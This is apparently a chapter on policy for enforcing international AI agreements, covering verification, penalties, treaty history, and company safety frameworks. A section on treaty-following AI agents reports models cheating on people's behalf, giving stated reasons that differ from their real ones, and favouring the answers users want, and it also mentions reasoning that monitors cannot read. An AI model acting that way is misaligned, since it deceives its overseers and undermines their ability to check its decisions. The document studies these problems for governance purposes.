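Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, and he points to the disputes over the North Korean and American withdrawals. But he assumes that little except reputation would hold a great power to the agreement, and warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A government that badly wanted to leave would probably do so anyway, and without a clause it would have no reason to give notice.

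### Pricing an escape from AI rules

An escape clause would let a state suspend a cap on training without withdrawing from the agreement, but it is hard to set an effective penalty for using the clause. After a six-month suspension, the state would still have its new model and could use it to write software, design weapons or help build the next one.

In the earlier example, breaking the rules in an ordinary year gained the state 2. If that advantage lasts six years instead of one, the gain is 12, which is more than the 10 it would lose by leaving the agreement. No price for the escape clause then makes the state comply in an ordinary year, because it will use the clause if the price is below 10 and leave if the price is above 10.

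Governments could respond by making membership more valuable, for example by having members also share chips, safety research and market access. If that made staying worth 30, any price between 12 and 30 would stop ordinary escapes. A lead in AI may be worth far more than 30 to a great power, but nobody knows how much, and two rivals are unlikely to agree on a figure.

Negotiators could instead try to remove the lasting advantage a state gains by using an escape clause. The escaping state might have to share its new model with the other parties, which would cancel its lead but put a dangerous system in more hands. It might have to delete the model afterwards, but other governments could not be sure that it had kept no copy, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. Or the other parties might get the right to exceed the cap by the same amount, much as trading partners could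 retaliate under GATT. That would be fair and would probably deter some escapes, but each escape that still happened would set off a short race.

Duties to test models or report accidents are much better suited to an escape clause. Suppose a cyberattack is shutting down hospitals, and a government wants to use a new model to find and repair the flaws it exploits before finishing the required tests. The agreement could allow this if the government tells the other parties within a day, completes the tests within a month, shares the results and accepts outside testers for its next model. The other parties can see whether the government meets these conditions, which are burdensome enough to discourage routine use. The clause should not cover publishing a model for anyone to download, because nobody can undo that when the emergency ends.

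For a cap on computing power, exemptions like those under the Montreal Protocol look more workable than escape clauses. A state would ask in advance to exceed the cap for one training run, stating its purpose and how much computing power it would use, and the other parties would decide before anyone gained a lead. But the state would have to tell its rivals what it planned to build, and they could refuse. A great power might accept that for a model that designs medicines, but probably not for a military one.

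## Who decides that a state has broken its word, and what follows

A state that has no lawful way out of a duty, or finds the lawful way too burdensome, can still break the duty quietly. Before it does, it has to guess whether other states will notice, whether they will agree that it was a breach, and how they will respond. An agreement can leave all three uncertain, sometimes because the negotiators intended this.

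### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose that secretly breaking a limit is worth *G* to a government. The other states have a chance *D* of seeing it and a chance *B* of judging that what they saw was a breach. If they do, they impose a penalty worth *P*. A government that cares only about these costs will comply when

*G* < *D* × *B* × *P*

Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating, the chance of detection is 80% and the penalty is 20. If the rule is clear enough that the other governments would judge detected cheating a breach nine times out of ten, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4, so the government complies. If the rule is so loose that they would do so only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 8 and the government cheats, even though the inspectors and the penalty are the same.

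| Chance of detection | Chance of a finding of breach | Penalty | Expected cost | Does a gain of 10 tempt the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 20 | 14.4 | No |
| 80% | 50% | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | 20 | 10 | It breaks even |
| 80% | 20% | 40 | 6.4 | Yes |

With the original inspectors and penalty, the chance of a finding has to be above 62.5% to deter cheating. If that chance stayed at 50%, even perfect detection would only make the expected penalty equal to the gain from cheating. Doubling the penalty would work if the other states stayed equally willing to impose it. But governments tend to hesitate over a verdict with drastic consequences, and if the chance of a finding fell to 20%, the expected penalty would be lower than before the increase.

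Precise wording helps mainly by raising *B*. Simmons (2010) explains in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that precise wording narrows the range of reasonable readings, which makes a violation harder to deny.

The three steps can be years apart. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency's board did not formally declare Iran in non-compliance until 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

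### Confused states and tempted ones

The formula assumes that a state breaks its word on purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that this is uncommon, and that states more often fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the means to comply, or because the changes a treaty requires take years.

Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main banned chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data, so fining them would not have helped.

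Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because a government can exploit it while complying with the literal text. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers complained about Japanese competition, the Nixon administration imposed no quota, but Japanese companies "voluntarily" agreed to sell less steel in the United States. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke GATT's rules.

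They also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit by a few miles an hour, and the police are content as long as few go much faster. How much non-compliance a treaty can survive depends on how much a breach would harm the other members.

Downs and colleagues reply that states comply without much enforcement because they choose treaties that are easy to keep, so their compliance doesn't show that they would keep harder ones.

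The naval treaty that limited the major powers' warships after 1922 left some terms undefined, such as "naval base" and "fortification". But its tonnage limits were exact, so vagueness can't explain why one Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser were each about 20% heavier than their governments had announced. Tonnage was harder to observe than it sounds, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

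World trade is a better test, because governments tightened the rules over several decades. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted those commitments without the stronger enforcement.

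Compliance rates cannot settle the argument, because both sides expect high compliance and little punishment in most existing treaties. Chayes and Chayes call their view an assumption that cannot be tested statistically. Downs and colleagues have trouble explaining the deep cuts that Washington and Moscow made to their missiles from 1987 without formal penalties. They suggest that the cuts looked deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that was about to disappear, but this is somewhat unconvincing because the treaty was signed four years before that system collapsed.

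The two accounts fit different states. A government that has nobody able to test an AI model needs training and equipment, and threatening it would be pointless. But if a government could gain a military lead from a secret model, it already understands its duty and needs a reason to fulfil it. Punishment matters most for this second kind of state, and an AI agreement that required a lot of the leading states would include several of them.

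### Penalties that nobody wrote down

Most treaties don't say what happens to a state that breaks them. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found formal penalties in 77 of the 234 agreements she sampled (33%). Penalties appeared in 46% of economic agreements and 44% of human rights agreements, but in only 17% of security agreements, where cheating can be most dangerous.

She argues that negotiators sometimes leave penalties out on purpose. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains no penalties even though states have strong reasons to cheat on it. Coffee agreements from the 1960s, by contrast, describe their penalties in great detail. In her account, the members of the nuclear treaty understood that cheating would be punished anyway.

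There is some evidence for this. In the 1970s, according to Chayes and Chayes, American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build plants that could have extracted plutonium. Both governments depended on the United States for their defence, so Washington could privately threaten a far worse penalty than a treaty would have listed.

An unwritten penalty can be adjusted to the offender, and a government may sign a treaty more readily if the text doesn't say how violators will be punished. But powerful states can then punish their friends more lightly, which Koremenos suspects is part of the attraction. A government thinking of cheating may also conclude that there is no penalty. If it expects an equal chance of no penalty or a penalty of 40, the average is 20. A cautious government would fear that more than a certain penalty of 20, but a reckless one would fear it less, and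 reckless governments most need deterring.

Koremenos's statistics give the idea only modest support. She built a model to predict which agreements should contain penalties and found 14 that should but don't. The nuclear treaty isn't one of them, and half are human rights agreements, where a simpler explanation is that governments didn't want to punish one another. One of the 14 is the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court, so an agreement can have a way to judge violations without specifying penalties. An agreement can also specify penalties but lack a practical way to decide whether a state has violated it.

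In an AI agreement, unwritten penalties might work against a country that buys its chips from the other members. They would be much less reliable between the United States and China, because each could retaliate.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, and Koremenos counts this as a formal penalty. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three main sponsors, could veto anything the Council proposed.

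The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. This is a sensible way to define the ban, because researchers need dangerous germs to make vaccines, and the wording also covers any germ that scientists invent later. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose too, but it has inspectors. Under the biological treaty, which has none, members exchange information voluntarily and discuss their suspicions with one another.

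The Soviet Union went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials soon suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Nobody could disprove it without access to the site. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light only through defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

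Even then there was no public penalty. The American and British governments raised the matter privately in 1990, when they also wanted Soviet cooperation on German reunification and nuclear weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Thirty years later, Russia itself made the first formal complaint to the Security Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

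From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose confidential information from drug companies and defence laboratories.

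The first objection was partly right, because a fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and an inspector can't see what its owner intends. But inspectors can sometimes infer a purpose from quantities. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found that about 17 tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria had gone missing, far more than hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had just lost a war. The protocol's inspectors would have had much weaker powers, but having them would probably still have been better than having no inspectors.

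The second objection is likely to come up again over AI. A lab's model weights, the numbers that training produces, are among its most valuable secrets, and an inspector who can examine them might also be able to copy them.

### The "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty

Under their 1972 treaty on missile defences, Washington and Moscow could each see much more of what the other was doing. Each watched the other by satellite, and the treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) forbade them to interfere with this surveillance or deliberately hide things. It also created a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to consider questions about compliance.

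Their most serious dispute was about what the words meant. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles. A separate note, Agreed Statement D, covered future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. According to NTI's summary, it obliged the two countries to discuss specific limits on them in the commission.

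In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme of research on missile defences, including weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test new kinds of defence. Under this "broad" reading, Article V covered only the technology of 1972. This reading relied partly on the treaty's definition of a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Supporters of the traditional, "narrow" reading took "currently" to mean that these were only examples.

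According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the broad reading let a country test new technology until the two sides agreed on limits, while the narrow reading barred testing until they agreed to allow it. Either country could refuse to agree, so the choice of reading determined whether testing could go ahead.

The Soviet government said that the American programme would violate the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new reading would gut the agreement, and many NATO allies also opposed the new reading. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* replied that the narrow reading was stopping American scientists from building on early breakthroughs. This was a reason to want the broad reading, but not evidence that the negotiators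 had agreed to it.

Supporters of the reading may not have expected that it could also undermine the American accusation that the Soviet Union was building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. An internal American paper, since published by the State Department, warned that the accusation depended on reading one sentence in the light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence relied on that sentence alone. If the United States read single sentences narrowly to free its own programme, the Soviet Union could do the same to defend its radar.

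Within weeks, Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, while insisting that the broad one was justified. Congress also demanded that the government keep to the narrow reading. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every planned test. The unit approved them on the ground that the devices were too weak, or otherwise unable, to work as real missile defences. It seems to have been conscientious, but its rules were classified and outsiders often couldn't observe the limits it relied on. Chayes and Chayes doubt Washington would have accepted the same assurance from Moscow.

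The Standing Consultative Commission handled smaller questions well. According to an American account of its first years, reproduced by Fredsakademiet, whenever the United States raised a concern, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or explained it satisfactorily. In 1978 the commission defined testing a radar "in an ABM mode". FAS's *Common Understanding* (1985) records a further understanding on air-defence radars at test sites, which the commission reached in June 1985, four months before McFarlane's interview.

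But the commission consisted of the two governments, so it could decide only what both accepted. The 1978 text, in FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission*, says that they will resolve any later doubts "on a mutually acceptable basis". That works when both sides want an answer and neither cares much which one they get. The commission could not decide whether the United States was allowed to test weapons in space, because both sides cared a great deal and neither could outvote the other. Congress, the allies and President Clinton did more to settle the matter, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the treaty in 1993.

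The commission couldn't settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar either, although that case was much clearer. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking satellites. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, but Moscow admitted the breach only in 1989, after Washington had tied progress on new arms agreements to the issue.

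A delay like that weakens deterrence even if the verdict is certain to come. If a government discounts future penalties by 10% a year, a penalty of 20 that arrives after six years deters it about as much as an immediate penalty of 11. In the first row of the table, this would cut the expected penalty for cheating from 14.4 to about 8, which is less than the gain of 10.

Even so, the radar rule worked better than a rule about purpose would have. Anyone with a satellite could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the Soviet claim that it was for tracking satellites was irrelevant. Under a ban on radars "intended for missile defence", that claim might have been enough to excuse it.

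### How much oversight arms treaties have

Many agreements lack even a commission. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by type of oversight. In the strictest group, inspectors check what states are doing. In the next, states only report on themselves, and in the third they only consult one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with inspections in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

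The finding is a rough count from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University with about 60 participants. According to one of the article's headings, 40% of "all regulated weapons" have no oversight, but the data cover agreements rather than weapons, and one agreement can matter far more than another. The oldest agreement limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, where anyone on the shore could count them. The data also don't show whether states broke the unsupervised agreements more often than the others.

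Wan and colleagues describe their strictest group as agreements with an independent inspecting body, which another team at the sprint found to be unusual. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 inspection arrangements in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements in two-party treaties, and in about half of those in larger treaties. International bodies were responsible for only 21% of all the arrangements, but for 9 of the 13 that involved challenge inspections, which follow an accusation. States seem willing to count a rival's missiles themselves but prefer an outsider to investigate a suspected breach, though 13 cases are too few to be sure.

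*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), also from the sprint, scores the strength of verification by combining six features, such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. All six concern how well someone can monitor compliance, so a treaty could score highly on every one without giving anyone the authority to decide that a state had broken it.

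### What AI inspectors could see

Most research on verifying AI agreements similarly focuses on the chips that developers need to train and run large models, because chips are physical objects and the most advanced ones come from few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the task into preventing states from escaping the controls, preventing them from acquiring hardware outside the controls, and finding hidden hardware. According to the paper, current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they would find a site the size of a single rack of computers.

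Inspectors would also want to know what declared chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. A state would declare its work, and inspectors could later ask it to show that this work produces the recorded codes. If the codes match, inspectors can be satisfied that the chips did nothing undeclared, without having read all the traffic at the time. The paper treats the recordings as raw evidence and leaves judging compliance to a later step.

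*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of checking a ban on certain kinds of research. It lists 28 possible methods, aimed at secret projects, declared high-risk organisations, the use of declared chips, and the spread of dangerous knowledge and equipment. Research is difficult to police because the same experiment can make a model safer or more powerful, and often does both.

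| Question | What inspectors might observe | What someone would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state hiding a data centre? | Large buildings, power supply, chip deliveries | Whether several small sites belong to one project |
| Are declared chips doing the declared work? | Whether the work matches the recorded traffic | Whether the agreement allows that work |
| Did a developer test its model? | Test records and results | Whether the test was good enough |
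| Is a laboratory doing banned research? | Staff, equipment and use of chips | What the research is for |

A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives this example and argues that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens.

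Negotiators can leave less to judgement by writing rules like the one the Soviet Union broke when it built the Krasnoyarsk radar. An agreement could treat any undeclared data centre above a certain size as a breach, whatever its owner is doing inside, along with any refusal to admit inspectors within ten days. A government could then no longer escape a finding of breach by claiming good intentions. Some states would break such rules through carelessness, so the first penalty should be mild.

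### Who could give the verdict

No rule of this kind can determine whether a safety test was good enough, so some disputes will need a judge. The United States and China would probably prefer a two-country commission, like the one for missile defences. It would be quick to set up, keep secrets reasonably well and clear up many misunderstandings, but it would fail whenever one side had a strong reason to disagree.

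Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments inspect their own AI companies for now while preparing an international inspectorate. This is realistic, but a government that wants its companies to beat their competitors is a poor judge of whether they are breaking the rules.

Bodies with many members can reach a verdict over one state's objections. The IAEA's board has 35 members, with 13 seats for countries that have advanced nuclear technology, and can report a state to the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency can't punish anyone itself, and any of five countries can veto a punishment by the Council. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have gone further. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, against Russia's opposition, to let the treaty's inspectors name who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended the voting rights of Syria, which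 was a much easier target than a great power would be.

The best arrangement for AI would probably separate fact-finding from punishment. A small panel of technical experts, chosen in advance, could have 60 days to report whether a state had run an undeclared project or tested a model inadequately. The report would stand unless the signatories unanimously rejected it, as in the WTO. Each government would then decide how to respond. This would make a finding more likely without requiring states to agree in advance to a fixed penalty, which the leading AI states would almost certainly refuse to do.

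They might also refuse the panel, or accept it and later keep it from working. The United States began blocking new judges for the WTO's appeals body because it objected to the body's rulings, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear a case. A losing country can now block a ruling by appealing it, which largely restores the old veto.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

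A more unusual proposal would try to prevent some breaches. Governments are likely to give more and more of their work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states build these agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty.

Before acting, such an agent would look for parts of the treaty that its task might violate and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it might consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the chance was above an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define.

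Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them, and defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme when satellites could not. An AI agent that simply obeyed its government would have no moral or career reasons to do the same. The paper cites experiments in which machines agreed to cheat on people's behalf far more often than humans did. If AI agents replace many of the people who might have exposed a breach, states will find it easier to hide one, unless the agents refuse to take part.

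But a refusal depends on how the agent interprets the treaty. Suppose a treaty sets the acceptable risk of a breach at 10%. One country's agent estimates a 5% chance that a planned operation is a breach and goes ahead, while a rival's agent estimates 40%. Both agents have followed their instructions, but their governments still disagree about what the treaty allows, as Washington and Moscow did in 1985. If the Reagan administration had used such agents to plan its tests, it could have given them the broad reading, and they would have approved the tests in good faith.

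The paper describes two ways to settle what a treaty means. Agents could apply the ordinary international rules of interpretation, which look to the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. But human lawyers who apply these rules often disagree, and American courts have sometimes applied different ones. Treaties written in several languages create further doubt, as when the English and French versions of the Geneva Protocol left it unclear whether tear gas was covered. Alternatively, the treaty could include special rules of interpretation and set up an arbitral body whose rulings every agent must follow. This second approach is much more promising, but it requires governments to accept an outside judge, which they have usually avoided.

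Legal skill is probably no longer the main obstacle. In one experiment, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international law competition received average to superior marks, some close to perfect, though the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. A larger worry is that an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The paper describes tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary law but then reached their answers by a different method. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might favour interpretations that suit its own government. Checking for these problems could become even harder if developers adopt "continuous thought" models, which leave no readable record of their reasoning.

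The paper argues that states might not need to understand an agent's reasoning if they could test its decisions on enough cases and were satisfied with the results. This seems reasonable for clear violations but less so for doubtful cases, where a government has the most to gain from an answer in its favor and the two sides may disagree about which answers are correct.

Current law may also make it difficult to treat an autonomous agent's action as an act of the state that uses it. A government could then blame a breach on its software, and other members might struggle to hold that government to account. The paper proposes a treaty clause making each state responsible for what its agents do. Any serious agreement that covers AI agents should include this clause, whether or not the agents are built to follow the treaty.

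Even an agent that followed the treaty perfectly would constrain only the work a government gave it. The government could use an ordinary agent for the forbidden task, quietly change the approved agent's instructions, or ask people to do it. Other states would therefore still need inspectors to verify which systems it was running and that nobody had altered them. Treaty-following agents could be useful sooner in a more modest role, refusing the clearest violations and sending doubtful cases to a joint panel before anyone acts. A government in a hurry might be tempted to avoid the wait by deciding that its case wasn't doubtful.

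## Agreements on evaluations and risk assessment

A panel of experts can rule on whether a developer tested an AI model properly only if the agreement at least roughly defines a proper test. Many governments and companies have promised to evaluate models, which means testing what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. These promises are popular partly because they impose little burden. A company that tests its model can still release it, and a country with no large developer may have nothing to test.

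### Six decisions in one duty

A duty to evaluate AI models has little effect until somebody decides which models to test, which tests to use, who runs them, what result calls for action, what that action is, and who learns the result. Leaving one of these undecided can undo good work on the others. For example, a developer could hire excellent outside testers, learn that its latest model gives useful help with nerve agents, and still release it because nobody had decided beforehand what result would be too dangerous.

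The table shows who makes each decision under three existing instruments.

| Decision | Seoul commitments (2024) | Council of Europe convention (2024) | Paris Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Each company | Each state, which also chooses how to deal with private companies | Nobody yet: "frontier models", with no definition |
| Which tests | Each company | Each state | Signatories, in a common framework they have yet to write |
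| Who runs them | Each company | Each state | Developers, with outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| What result calls for action | Each company | Each state | National authorities, if they set standards |
| What action | Each company, which promises not to develop or deploy a model above its own limit | Each state, which must at least consider bans | National authorities; developers promise to be able to shut models down |
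| Who learns the result | Mostly each company | Each state, which reports to the other parties | The public, if the findings are "non-sensitive" |

None of the three names a test result that would oblige anyone to stop.

### Companies that choose their own limits

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

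The companies set these thresholds themselves. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop common thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, the governments that signed the Paris Declaration were still promising to establish a common framework.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The companies had promised their frameworks by February 2025, so the six were about ten months late, but the commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

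AI companies' published frameworks differ on what counts as a disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI's limit for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither the risk nor the harm. A terrorist cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people and cost $50 billion would be far above xAI's limit but below OpenAI's.

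Even with the exact figures, a tester cannot tell when to stop a release, because no company specifies what probability of such a disaster it would accept. Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to an attacker is meaningful.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and they measure what a company wrote down, so a company with careful staff but a short document scores badly. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42.

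They also find, more usefully, that a framework which copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% on analysing risk, which includes setting thresholds. Companies already know how to write much firmer promises about procedure than most of them have made. Vague thresholds are more excusable, because nobody has yet written very good ones.

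### Revising the limits

A company can also change its framework whenever it likes. In February 2025, xAI published a draft that committed it to outside testing of its safeguards and set specific limits on what its models could do. In July it released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability. The final version of the framework, published in August, dropped those limits and replaced the commitment to outside testing with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

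One version of Google DeepMind's safety framework gave a doubling in the speed of AI research, compared with 2020–2024, as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published long explanations for the change. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between that February and May, and a fifth since then. Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, because a policy would soon be useless without updates. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company is learning or backsliding unless it explains each change, as Anthropic did and the other two companies did not.

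Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards, or justify a release, if its competitors already take similar risks. This is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But suppose two rivals each accept any release at most 10% riskier than the other's latest model. After eight alternating releases, the risk they accept can more than double without either company breaking its own rule.

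Laws have started to give these frameworks some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. The European Union partly avoids this problem with a code of practice that specifies what a framework must contain. In July 2026, as the legal deadlines approached, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

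### Promises to the White House

The evidence is better for an earlier set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models with outside experts, protect them from theft and share information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, two researchers separately answered every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. All the researchers then discussed any disagreements.

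The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe this result as average compliance of 53%, but it is closer to a measure of disclosure. The researchers recorded a "no" when they found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some companies probably did more than they disclosed, particularly on protecting their models from theft, where the average score was about 17%. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

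The companies look worse on evaluation than they do on average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk in the commitments, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies tend to do that anyway to sell their models.

The study also shows how hard vague wording makes it to judge a breach. The two researchers gave the same answer in only 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), even though they were answering much narrower questions than the original commitments pose. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. One commitment was to protect children, and Meta was given the point because it worked with child protection charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

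Wang and colleagues conclude that a commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they changed. Such a report would help show how much the companies would have done without the commitments, which can't be determined from the researchers' scores. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 44.6%, and the researchers suspect that the early ones signed promises that already suited them. Downs and colleagues suspected the same of states that comply with treaties.

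### The Council of Europe's risk assessments

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing in a treaty to a duty to evaluate AI systems. It requires each party to have measures for assessing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an assessment must consider how people will use the system and how likely and severe its effects are. Assessors must document and monitor the risks, and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. The article also calls for testing before first use, where appropriate.

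This is a fairly good list of what an assessor should consider. But it doesn't specify any test or independent tester, and a government that finds a serious risk can choose its own response.

A government may not need to do anything new to comply. In its official commentary on its AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. Non-binding guidance can also count. The commentary is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government could use it to argue that it can ratify without changing anything.

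*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to reconstruct how negotiators arrived at this text. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Many EU governments cared more about attracting members than about an ambitious text, and they could accept a weaker treaty because the EU's AI Act would bind them to stricter rules anyway. Campaign groups did not get most of the much tougher duties they wanted, but Hoxtell credits them with the requirement in Article 16 to assess impacts.

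The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to apply to them unless a state opted out. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept rules for companies only in states that opted in. Congress had passed no general law on AI in the private sector, and American negotiators did not want to commit to rules before Congress had legislated.

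The treaty largely follows the United States' position. It applies automatically to public authorities and to companies that work for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may decide how, and must declare its choice. That choice is wide, as the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show. Norway will apply the treaty's main duties to private companies in full, and the EU will apply them through the AI Act. Ukraine promises to take "other appropriate measures" but does not describe them.

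The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that China could not join without accepting limits on how its security services use AI. EU governments insisted on an exemption like the one in the AI Act, and the Americans eventually gave way. Each side therefore kept the activity it least wanted regulated out of the treaty.

Governments also resisted detailed rules on research, and the treaty mostly excludes systems that are not yet available for use. For the most dangerous models, this exemption may matter more than either of the other two, because a developer usually discovers what a new model can do before releasing it, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

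These concessions have attracted very little participation so far. The United States signed, but Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. As of 23 October 2026, the EU was the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified, so the convention can't take effect before 2027. EU officials had known throughout the talks that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, so the EU had almost nothing to change.

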